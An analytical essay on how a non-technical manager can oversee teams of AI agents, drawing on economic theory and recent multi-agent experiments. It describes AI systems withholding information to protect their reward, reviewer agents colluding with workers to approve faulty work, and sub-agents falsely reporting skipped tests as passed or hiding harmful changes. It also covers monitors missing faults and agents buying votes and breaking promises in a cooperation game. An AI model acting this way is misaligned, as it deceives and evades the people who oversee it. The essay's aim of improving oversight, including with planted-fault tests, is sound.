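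Assigning authority to those who answer for the result is also difficult in practice. Park points out that managers remain responsible for their decisions while the AI vendor's training limits which recommendations they can get. In Park's experiments, a version of Meta's Llama model that had been through alignment training was much less able than the earlier version to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it. Better prompts cannot remove such limits. Aghion and Tirole report a growing view among legal specialists that liability should partly follow real authority, with directors more liable if they oversee fewer activities. Applying this view to AI agents might shift some responsibility to the vendor from an overseer who could not evaluate the work.

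### What a contract leaves out

If the manager could write rules for every situation, it would hardly matter who had authority. Economists call such a set of rules a complete contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that people can rarely write one because they cannot foresee every situation, covering those they do foresee takes too much effort, and a court may be unable to verify what happened.

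They argue that the reward function, which scores an AI system's behaviour during training, is incomplete for similar reasons, so misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends this argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to assign the right reward to every possible answer to every input.

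Someone must then make the decisions the contract does not cover. According to the economic theory of property rights, these should go to the party whose uncontracted choices affect the joint result more. In some cases, the best solution is to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears the full consequences of its decisions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to giving an AI system the true human goal instead of a narrow target. A program rewarded only for filled appointments might call anxious patients five times a day. If its reward also fell when patients complained or left the clinics, it would have an incentive not to, even without a rule against it.

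People also rely on unwritten terms. In one example, a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room and doesn't mention the vase that later appears in her path. She walks around it because she knows that breaking it would be wrong and that she might lose money or her job. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. An agent that shares enough of this understanding with its overseer needs fewer written rules.

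A contract can also be incomplete on purpose, because both sides expect to know more later and plan to revise it. The manager might approve a trial at one clinic and settle the remaining rules once she has seen which patients the program skips. This works only if the agent accepts the revision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a strategic AI system might withhold information to protect its original reward. They suggest that its willingness to ask for human input could indicate that its goals match the overseer's, since a well-aligned system loses less when it is overruled. However, counting the agent's questions would not be enough to show that its goals match, because a misaligned agent could ask only when it expected the manager to agree.

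## What changes when there is a team to supervise?

Several agents built the clinic manager's prediction program. If it skips the wrong patients, the record-cleaning agent may have misread a column, the programming agents may have chosen a poor method, or the testing agent may have missed a fault. She can't tell from the program's results which of these happened.

### Joint output

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz give the example of two men who lift heavy cargo into a truck together. Nobody can tell from the total weight loaded how much each man lifted, so either can take it easy and let the other share the loss. Alchian and Demsetz propose a monitor who watches how each man works and keeps whatever income is left after paying them, which gives her a reason to watch carefully.

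This monitor must be able to recognize good work while it is happening. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) describes a way to do without that ability. Suppose each of four workers can add $100 to the team's output through an effort that costs him $60. If they divide the output equally, a worker gets back only $25 of the $100 he adds, so nobody makes the effort. No other way of dividing the whole output would make all four work either. Each worker would have to lose at least $60 when one of them slacks, for a total of $240, but output falls by only $100.

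An outsider can solve this by paying each worker $70 if the total reaches $400 and nothing if it falls short. Each worker then gains $10 by making the effort, if the others do too, and the outsider keeps $120. She needs to see only the total, but she must know what total a hard-working team can reach. Everyone also goes unpaid if one member's bad luck leaves the total short, and a worker who expects a colleague to fail has no reason to try. The clinic manager would have to wait months for a total to measure.

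She has one advantage over the monitor at the truck: her agents leave logs, and she can replace parts of their work. She could pay a statistician to clean a few hundred records by hand, then run the program on those. If the predictions improve, the record-cleaning was probably at fault. This test can't isolate a fault that lies in how two parts fit together. If one agent writes dates with the day first and another reads them with the month first, replacing either part to match the other removes the fault.

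### How large should the team be?

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, builds a model in which the overseer sees only a noisy measure of the team's total output. She chooses how many agents to use and how large a bonus to pay each of them per unit of measured output. The agents dislike uncertain pay. Ray suggests that this could apply to AI agents because a very low payment might use up an agent's budget and shut it down. For a team of *n* identical agents, the best bonus is:

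*b* = *q* / (1 + *r* × *c* × *G*(*n*) × σ²)

Here *q* is the value of a unit of output, *r* is the agents' dislike of risk, *c* is their cost of effort and σ² is the noise in the measure. *G*(*n*) describes how the noise grows with the team, and Ray assumes it grows faster than the team does.

If *G*(*n*) is *n*² and the product of *r*, *c* and σ² is 0.01, the best team has ten agents, each with a bonus of half of *q*. If σ² quadruples and the overseer keeps all ten agents, she has to cut the bonus to a fifth of *q*. She earns 25% more by cutting the team to five and keeping the bonus at half of *q*. Ray proves that whenever *G* is a power of *n*, the best response to a noisier measure is to change the size of the team and keep the bonus the same.

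The overseer can also hire a supervisor, possibly another AI agent, who spends resources on making the measure more accurate. With the same *G*, this is worthwhile only if it allows the team to more than double in size. Better supervisors can handle larger teams, and matching them with the best workers is efficient. In this model, a better supervisor can measure output with fewer resources, but she need not be able to produce it herself.

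The result about team size seems more useful for current AI agents than the result about bonuses, since the agents are not paid. An overseer who has trouble judging a team's work should use a smaller team. How much smaller depends on *G*, which Ray assumes and does not measure.

### What gets lost between layers

Larger organizations usually need more layers of management, and each layer can distort what the leaders intended. Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) assumes that each layer loses a fixed fraction of that intent. If each layer passes on 90%, about 73% (0.9³) remains after three layers.

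| Intent each layer passes on | Left after 3 layers | Left after 5 layers | Left after 10 layers | Most layers that keep 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 2 |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 4 |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 22 |

Patacconi (2005), in *Optimal Coordination in Hierarchies*, distinguishes this loss of information from shirking, which Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz studied in 1978 and Yingyi Qian in 1994. In models of shirking, the loss depends on how hard people at each level work, which pay and monitoring can change.

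Patacconi adds a third kind of loss, in which badly coordinated subordinates do the same work twice. If 10% of the work is duplicated at each of three layers, the organization does 1.1³ times the necessary work, or about 33% more than it needs to. With five subordinates per manager, the top layer has one manager and the third has 25. Eliminating duplication at either layer saves the same amount of work, but at the top only one person has to make the effort. The clinic manager can therefore save a lot of work by giving the orchestrator clear instructions, which requires her to know what she wants but not how to program.

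These models suggest keeping chains of AI agents short when each agent hands part of its task to another. In Williamson's model, the missing 27% is merely wasted, but an agent that misunderstands its instructions may change the live booking system. But an orchestrator can easily copy the manager's exact words to every sub-agent, so the last agent doesn't have to work from a summary of a summary, though it may still misinterpret those words.

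Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, are concerned that agents in a long chain will comply with any request that doesn't break an explicit rule. Small misunderstandings then travel down the chain because no agent stops to question them. They propose several safeguards:

- Each agent checks the agent directly below it and sends a signed report upwards. If A delegates to B and B to C, then A does not monitor C but checks how well B does so, perhaps relying on a trusted third party that has certified B's methods.
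- Liability follows the same path. If C's mistake harms A, then B answers to A for it and can seek compensation from C.
- At set points in the chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens below it or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. Tomašev and colleagues call these points liability firebreaks.
- An agent may pass on only the permissions that a subtask requires.
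- Agents split up any task whose result is too hard to verify until somebody can verify the pieces.

For the clinic manager, a firebreak could mean that the orchestrator's supplier guarantees the work of every sub-agent, including those from other companies. She would then have one party to hold responsible and would not need to understand the chain. However, Tomašev and colleagues propose firebreaks but do not test them. A signature proves who wrote a report but not that the report is right, so if B misjudges C's work, A receives a report that is authentic but wrong. Checking each agent's work separately would also miss the day-and-month error if each agent's dates were correct by its own convention.

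### Can the agents check one another?

A team can also reduce what the overseer has to know, because she can give the same work to several agents and compare their answers. If three checkers each miss 20% of faults and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same fault 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the time. The overseer doesn't need to know which checker is right, because she can send anything that any of them flags to a statistician.

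This produces more false alarms. If each checker also flags 5% of sound work, at least one of the three flags about 14% of it. If the manager acts only when at least two of them flag the work, false alarms fall to 0.7%, but the share of missed faults rises to 10.4%.

The larger problem is correlated errors, mistakes that several checkers tend to make on the same cases. Three copies that all miss the same 20% of faults still miss 20% together. Checkers that share only half of their mistakes are not much better. Suppose 10% of faults are undetectable by any checker, and each checker independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each checker then misses 20% overall, while three together miss 10.1% and a hundred would still miss 10%.

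### How similar are AI models' mistakes?

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so a measure of how similar their mistakes are has to allow for this. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If the actual figure is 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) refines this measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement. Among the 130 models in the study, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. AI judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after allowing for those models' accuracy.

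In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models again had more errors in common. When one model marked others against its own answers, it overrated less accurate models and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked right answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A weaker overseer who marks work this way will therefore reject some of a stronger agent's correct work.

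More recent models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 92% of the time on average. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For *n* judges with average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

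*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (3/2.12). The checkers in the example above, who share half of their mistakes, have a correlation of 0.44.

Weaker judges were useful because they made different mistakes. The errors of a leading model and a small, openly available one had a correlation of only 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models, which were right about 66% of the time, to six leading ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90% to 91.5%, though GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group was the most accurate. So an overseer can improve on her agents' judgement without matching their competence, as long as she makes mistakes on different cases.

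Using a different type of AI may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, another kind of AI judge. Some of these may not be real errors, since the human raters whose marks were treated as correct sometimes disagreed with each other.

Agents can also act alike because they have the same information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. With two of the models tested, groups used the capacity much better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. The manager might get more from three checkers by giving them different materials, such as the program, the raw records and a list of past complaints, but the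 experiment did not test checking.

### Collusion between supervisor and worker

A checker may also notice a fault and keep quiet. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models a supervisor who sometimes finds evidence about a worker that the principal can't see. The supervisor can hide the evidence but not forge it. If revealing it would cost the worker $100, he will pay up to $100 for silence. The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least $100 for such evidence, or by reducing what the worker has to lose. If secret payments are hard to make, so that the supervisor gets only half the value of a bribe, a $50 reward is enough. The principal has to know how much the worker gains from silence, but she doesn't need to understand the work.

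AI agents don't need money to collude. If a developer trains a reviewer and a programmer on whether users accept the finished project, both gain when the reviewer approves a faulty program. Two copies of one AI model might also share a goal, so neither would have to bribe the other. Ray's model leaves out collusion because the supervisor there can make the measure of output more or less accurate but cannot hide the result.

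Collusion and shared blind spots look the same to an overseer who sees only the approvals. She could tell them apart by planting faults. If a reviewer reports 80% of the planted faults when it believes a stranger wrote the program, and 30% when it believes a teammate did, the difference can't be due to a blind spot. The cause might be favouritism rather than a deliberate arrangement, but either way she should find a different reviewer.

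### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that even without blind spots or collusion, teams can do worse than a single agent. They gave the same job to one agent and to a team of nine built from the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the job into eight parts and gave each to a different programmer.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost target.

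Teams put less weight on safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview (3 points) and 12 to 17 points for the others. How a model performed alone, or in a team on another task, was a poor guide to how a team of that model would perform.

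Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. They used another model to read the records of each run. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, or to try to fix the problem once they discovered it. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, averaged over the five models, and how much of the improvement remained after allowing for these three behaviours.

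| Arrangement | Extra share of sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Remaining after allowing for testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 (not significant) | 3 |
| Written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| One agent working alone | 24 | 4 |
| Safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 | 12 |

One of the eight programmers was the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The written specification seems to have worked differently, by making each programmer more cautious. It did not reliably help to have agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, or to tell every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole program.

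The evidence from the news task is weaker. The three behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage there, which was not statistically significant, and a safety lead alone improved the average by less than 2 points. The lead and the specification together still closed about two thirds of the gap. An independent ethics lead also helped in a third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals.

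The single agents built a safer program with the same models, so the teams did not fail for lack of skill. An overseer who responded by learning to program or hiring more reviewers would have solved the wrong problem. The clinic manager could instead make one agent responsible for making sure no patient drops out of the scheme, and let it change any part of the system. She needs to know which harms matter and that somebody must look at the whole system.

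### Agents that serve different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents serving different users who had to share something, such as a computing budget or a calendar. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, teams with a separate agent for each user generally did worse than a single coordinator that served everyone.

In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team whose members could message each other achieved 30%. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a team lead improved results at every team size. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

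Another setting was a fully booked clinic where urgent patients needed same-day appointments. To fit one in, an agent had to free a routine patient's slot and rebook that patient. Opus 5 teams managed this for 70.5% of urgent patients and the coordinator for 84.3%. The teams often failed even when one agent had all the facts. This was true of 80% of the missed cases in which the facts had arrived over several calls. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending the call. The teams' success rate rose to 95.3%. A clinic manager could have written those instructions without knowing how the agents work.

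A team lead did not help everywhere. When personal assistants placed group orders, they often missed one user's special request, and allowing only a lead to check out made almost no difference. Of the Opus 5 orders that had gone wrong, 47% honoured the request when a lead handled the checkout, compared with 46% when the team just tried again. The rate rose to 73% when the system blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The requests had nearly always been sent, but the agent placing the order often had not seen them in time. An overseer would have had to find this out from the records to choose the right remedy, which requires some diagnostic skill, even if it requires no skill at the task itself.

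## What have experiments with AI managers found?

Experiments with orchestrators have had results as mixed as those with team leads. These experiments matter to the clinic manager because she could have given the whole job to a single agent, and because she oversees an orchestrator that programs much better than she does.

### Does an orchestrator help at all?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Some used a single agent, some used three agents working separately with a program that simply joined their answers, and some used three agents working under an orchestrator. Teams and single agents had about the same computing budget, so a team that used more of it on messages had less left for the task. The table shows average success rates.

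| Task | One agent | Three agents without coordination | Three agents with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions for a financial analyst | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Making items in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Office work, such as email and calendars | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Finding facts across many websites | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Jobs on a command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |

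Teams with an orchestrator succeeded 81% more often than single agents on the financial questions, but only half as often on the Minecraft tasks. A question about a merger is easy to divide: one agent can read news about regulators, another can read the companies' official filings, and a third can assess the likely effect on operations. The orchestrator then combines what they find. Making a Minecraft wall takes a few steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the stone, craft the wall. The orchestrator assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, although only the third had anything useful to do.

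Most of the gain on the financial questions came from dividing the work, since three agents without coordination already reached 55%. Teams with an orchestrator did better than uncoordinated teams on five of the six tasks. But dividing a job among several agents often works no better than giving it to one.

Agents can also coordinate without an orchestrator. Those that debated their answers with each other did slightly worse than orchestrated teams on the financial questions (61%) and bug fixing (49%), and slightly better on Minecraft (33%), office work (66%) and web research (35%).

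Kim and colleagues conclude that teams of agents stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. An overseer could apply this rule without understanding the work, if somebody can mark a sample of it. The rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task on bug fixing and command-line jobs. But the evidence is weaker than they suggest. They estimated that extra agents help less on easier tasks, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for having only six kinds of task (p = 0.105).

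### Directing a weaker worker

In the simplest kind of management experiment, one model directs another. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) paired a strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a much cheaper one, GPT-5-mini, on 200 tasks fixing bugs in real software. The strong model was the manager and could not open any files. It read the description of the bug and sent the worker to investigate two or three specific things, such as how a certain function handles a missing value. The worker reported back in ordinary language, and the manager either asked for more or wrote a plan. After the worker carried out the plan, the manager reviewed the result and could ask for corrections.

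| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Strong model's tokens per task | Weak model's tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong manager directs weak worker | 62% | 6,600 | 60,000 |
| Strong model alone | 60% | 30,000 | none |
| Strong manager only reviews weak worker | 53% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Weak model alone | 51% | none | 15,000 |

With a strong manager, the weak worker did about as well as the strong model alone, but the strong model alone used more than four times as many expensive tokens. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and these counts are estimates.) The result is close to what Garicano's model predicts, because in that model the scarce expert spends her time only where her knowledge helps.

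The manager's own ability seems to have been essential. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 22 by itself and 21 when another copy of GPT-5-mini managed it. With Claude as the manager, the same worker solved 32. Liu reports that the weak manager's plans sounded plausible but named files that did not exist or missed the cause of the bug, and that the worker followed them. Identical runs on small subsets can differ by 10 percentage points, so the one-task difference doesn't establish that a weak manager does harm. But this one brought no visible benefit and used five times as many tokens.

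Liu also concludes that a manager helps by directing the worker and not merely by reviewing its work, since a manager that only reviewed added 2 percentage points and one that also directed added 11. This could be right, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The worker used twice as many tokens when the manager directed it, so some of the gain may have come from the extra computation. Liu also improved the review-only procedure partway through the 200 tasks. And the reviewer saw only the changed code and a summary of the worker's actions. It might have caught more if it had been able to run the program.

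Directing from reports also has a weakness. In one case, the manager's plan left out a parameter that the fix required, because none of the reports had mentioned it. The worker noticed this while making the change and added the parameter unasked, but it would have failed if it had followed its instructions exactly.

How tightly the manager should control the worker also seems to depend on the stage of the work. The worker solved 26 of 50 tasks when it had to follow every instruction exactly and 27 when it could always use its own judgement. It solved 32 when it had freedom on the first attempt and then had to follow the manager's corrections exactly. By then, the manager had seen how the first attempt went wrong.

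### The power to send work back

Reviewing may even make some work slightly worse. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of five agents write business reports about 43 laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. One team wrote each report with a manager who could reject an agent's work and demand a revision, up to twice. Another team, with the same models in the same roles, wrote it with a manager who could only comment.

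A panel of five AI judges rated the reports from the second kind of team more useful (4.72 against 4.62 on a scale from 1 to 5) and clearer. The teams whose managers could reject work used 51.5% more tokens. Their reports were no longer than the others but contained 53% more words such as "may" and "could".

Agachan and colleagues traced the difference to the revisions. The two kinds of team produced equally hedged first drafts. When the manager demanded changes, the writer typically kept nearly 90% of the draft but softened its claims and added qualifications.

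But a tenth of a point is a small difference, and people did not clearly share the judges' preference. Two human raters compared the reports on 20 of the laptops and chose the report from the team without revisions in 21 of 39 cases, which is close to chance. More hedging may also be an improvement if the original claims were too confident. The clinic manager would probably prefer a research summary with too many qualifications to one with too few.

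Agachan and colleagues suggest that a manager should have the power to send work back only when it can verify something. This is sensible, but their experiment didn't test it. The only checkable facts were the laptops' specifications, and 85 of the 86 reports got all of them right, so the managers had almost nothing to correct.

### A weaker manager over stronger workers

Liu did not test a weak manager over a strong worker, which is closer to the clinic manager's position. Liu does cite a 31% gain from such an arrangement in the study by Kim and colleagues, but this figure is misleading. It comes from web research with models from one company. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 directed the stronger Sonnet 4.5, the team succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 32% for an all-Sonnet 4.5 team. Another table in the same paper implies 43% for the all-strong team, which would make the team with the weak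 manager one point worse. With models from OpenAI and Google, teams with a weak manager were 13 and 14 points worse than all-strong teams.

A strong orchestrator with weak sub-agents did worse still, scoring 2 to 5 points lower than a weak orchestrator with strong sub-agents in all three companies' models. Each figure comes from about 100 tasks, so any one of these gaps could be due to chance.

A weak model did less harm when it debated with a stronger model than when it managed stronger agents. Agents running the full GPT-5 succeeded 21% of the time when the smaller GPT-5 nano directed them, compared with 34% when GPT-5 did. But when two copies of GPT-5 nano debated with one GPT-5, the group succeeded 51% of the time, about as often as three copies of GPT-5 (50%). In a debate, the strongest member can argue against a bad idea, whereas agents under a manager work on whatever it assigns them.

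Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, also tested a small model in charge of a stronger one. They used GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that may require web searches, calculations or reading files. Their orchestrator can only create a sub-agent for the next part of the job or give the final answer. It writes the instructions for each sub-agent and chooses the background information, tools and model.

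| Who answers the 165 questions | Correct | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash alone, in a standard loop | 49% | $0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, directed by the small Qwen3-8B | 57% | $0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, directed by Qwen3-8B after training | 68% | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, directed by another Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | $0.79 |

In the second row, a stronger worker did better under a weak manager, but the gain could be due to repeated attempts and better software, with the manager's direction adding little or nothing. The small orchestrator could make up to ten attempts, each with a new sub-agent that could take 50 steps, while the model alone had a single run of up to 500 steps. After each attempt, a further model read the record and summarized what remained to be done. This arrangement cost about five times as much as running the model alone. Gemini 3 Flash alone got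 66% right when it ran in OpenHands, which is different software for running agents.

The comparison between orchestrators is cleaner because the sub-agents stayed the same. A better orchestrator raised the score from 57% to 80%. An overseer who is much weaker than her agents may therefore waste a good part of their ability, even if the team does better than one agent alone.

### What does an orchestrator have to be good at?

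Training closed half of this gap. Ruan and colleagues trained the small model on 2,000 records of Gemini 3 Flash orchestrating other jobs. The records showed how to divide up and assign work, not how to carry it out, so orchestration seems to be partly a skill of its own. However, the trained model also made 56% more attempts, so it may have learned partly to keep trying. This kind of training also needs a better orchestrator to imitate, which may not exist when the agents are more capable than anyone who could supervise them.

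Part of the skill is knowing what to tell each worker. On 50 of the questions, the team answered 86% correctly when sub-agents received only their instructions, 84% when they also received all of the orchestrator's information, and 96% when the orchestrator selected the relevant information to add. The clinic manager has a similar task when she briefs her orchestrator. It needs information about how receptionists record a cancellation, but probably not about how the clinics chose their booking system.

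An orchestrator also has to learn from failed attempts. In one task, the orchestrator had to find how many figures in a museum's set of Chinese zodiac animals have a visible hand. It first guessed the wrong catalogue numbers, and when a sub-agent reported that these belonged to other works, the orchestrator warned the next sub-agent not to use them. Before running out of time, a later sub-agent noticed that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves. The orchestrator passed this on, hypothesized that the other eleven figures had visible hands, and sent more sub-agents to check. It gave the correct answer on its tenth attempt.

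Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, varied the sizes of the orchestrator and the sub-agents separately, also on GAIA. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters could reason at length before acting, it answered 23.0% of questions correctly with the smallest sub-agents, 23.0% with medium ones and 23.6% with the largest. Without this reasoning, it scored 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%.

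Żywot and colleagues conclude that a team's performance depends mainly on the orchestrator's capacity, though their results support this more clearly for reasoning than for size. With a medium orchestrator and medium sub-agents, letting the orchestrator reason raised the score by about 10 points, while letting only the sub-agents reason raised it by 3. When every agent could reason, replacing the medium orchestrator with the largest one lowered the score from 24.8% to 21.2%.

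The orchestrator also used its sub-agents less when it could reason. Its tool calls fell from 2.7 to 1.1 per question, which may be why the size of the sub-agents stopped mattering.

The same small orchestrator model, Qwen3-8B, reached 57% on GAIA when Ruan and colleagues gave it Gemini 3 Flash as a worker. The two set-ups differed in many ways, but the much stronger worker very likely made a difference. When they kept Gemini 3 Flash as the orchestrator and changed only the workers, scores ranged from 61% to 80%. That range is nearly as wide as the gap between their best and worst orchestrators.

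Together with the results of Kim and colleagues, this suggests that neither the manager's ability nor the worker's always matters more. A small model may be enough for a worker that only has to fetch a web page or run a calculation, but the worker's ability matters a great deal when it has to decide what to search for and how to interpret the results.

### Workers with a reason to hold back

In all of these experiments, the agents worked towards the same goal. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave agents conflicting interests in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*. In each round of their game, five agents each receive 20 tokens of play money and decide how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among the agents. If all five contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If one keeps its 20 tokens and the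 other four contribute everything, it ends with 45.6 and the others end with 25.6 each. In some versions, one of the five agents is a manager who sees what each agent contributed and can fine or reward them.

Without a manager or any communication, agents running Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of cases, and those running Qwen Plus never did. With a manager running the same model, Grok agents always contributed. Qwen agents contributed 56 to 76% of the time, but still broke many of their promises about how much they would give.

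The researchers also put managers in charge of workers running a different model. Qwen workers contributed something in 91 to 95% of cases under each of three managers, but their average contribution was 19.0 tokens under Grok, 18.4 under Claude and 13.4 under GPT-4o. GPT-4o had cooperated almost perfectly when it played without a manager, while Grok had mostly kept its tokens. So a model that cooperates well as a worker isn't necessarily good at getting others to cooperate. None of these managers issued any fines or rewards, so the difference must have come from what they said or contributed, or from the workers' expectations.

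A bad manager may be worse than none. Claude workers contributed an average of only 10.0 tokens under a Qwen manager, while four Claude agents and one Qwen agent playing without a manager averaged 19.5. This comparison suggests that a weak manager can roughly halve what good workers contribute, although Seyedin and colleagues conclude that it cannot break them. They ran each of these arrangements only twice, so the figures are rough.

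A manager may also have interests of its own. In versions where the agents elected their manager, Claude and Qwen agents made private deals, such as offering rewards in exchange for votes. When the job came with a salary, agents running three other models also began making such deals.

### Would these managers notice hidden faults?

In the game, managers see exactly how much everyone contributed, so their detection rate is 100% by design. The clinic manager doesn't have this information about her agents. A fairer comparison would show managers only what the workers claimed to have contributed.

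In most of the other experiments, researchers measured success with an answer key or software tests. They did not examine whether the manager could tell good work from bad, though a manager who can't will often accept a wrong answer. Orchestrators caught some honest mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that logical contradictions occurred at a rate of 9.1% in teams with an orchestrator, compared with 12.3 to 18.7% for single agents. But a contradiction is easier to catch than a false report that agrees with everything else.

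The orchestrators also had little chance to find faults that sub-agents had hidden. In the system built by Ruan and colleagues, the orchestrator relies on reports and summaries of the sub-agents' work instead of inspecting it directly. For the GAIA questions, its instructions were: "If a result looks correct and was verified, trust it and complete". This approach makes sense when sub-agents are honest and each further check costs money. But a result could meet both conditions even if the sub-agent ran only half its tests and reported a pass.

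More access would not necessarily have helped. In early trials on five tasks, Liu let the manager open the files. It would read one, wrongly declare that the bug was already fixed, and stop investigating. The team solved at most one of the five tasks this way. When the manager could not see the files, the team solved two, or three if the manager could ask the worker for more information. Five tasks are too few to prove much, but confidently misreading the available evidence is a familiar failure.

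Success rates can therefore make the wrong manager look better. Suppose sub-agents hide a harmful change in 10 of 1,000 jobs. One orchestrator directs them well, completes 800 jobs and notices none of the harmful changes. Another directs them badly, completes 570 and notices all ten. If the tests cover only the requested work, the first looks far better, although the clinic manager might well prefer the second.

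She could also test her own orchestrator with a planted fault. The supplier could have one sub-agent skip half of its tests and report that they had all passed. She would not need to know how to program to see whether the orchestrator told her about the skipped tests.

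## Which properties of human staff do the models assume that AI agents lack?

If the clinic manager had hired a human statistician to build the prediction program, she would still be unable to judge it, but she would have other reasons to trust him. He would have a salary and a reputation to lose, he would have been trained by competent statisticians, and he would probably struggle with the same cases as his colleagues. Economists could take these properties for granted because they were writing about people. Most of their models also assume that the overseer will be as competent in ten years as she is today.

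### Something to lose

Suppose the statistician earns $20,000 a year more than he could in any other job, and expects to do so for ten more years. Skipping the tests on the manager's program would save him work worth $5,000. If discovery would end his career, he risks losing $200,000, so skipping the tests is worth it only if the chance of discovery is below 2.5%. A colleague, a later client or a court might discover it instead of the manager, even years afterwards. Because he has a career to lose, a client who cannot judge his work benefits from the judgement of everyone else who may see it. In the rule for spot checks, the loss of his career is the large penalty that lets an overseer with a low detection rate deter cheating.

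An AI agent has no salary, and no next job once it finishes its current one. It also needs less discipline, since it gains no free time by skipping tests. But Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that agents already pursue goals that no human fully controls, so the law will have to give the agents themselves incentives, whether or not they are conscious.

Penalties in training are one substitute for a threat to someone's career, but they work differently. Arbel and colleagues compare a model in training to a puppy scolded for urinating indoors, which may learn to avoid the living room but think the bedroom is allowed. A statistician who thinks of a shortcut that nobody has ever punished can still work out that he might lose his job for taking it. A model has only the general lesson it learned in training, and it loses nothing if that lesson doesn't cover the new case.

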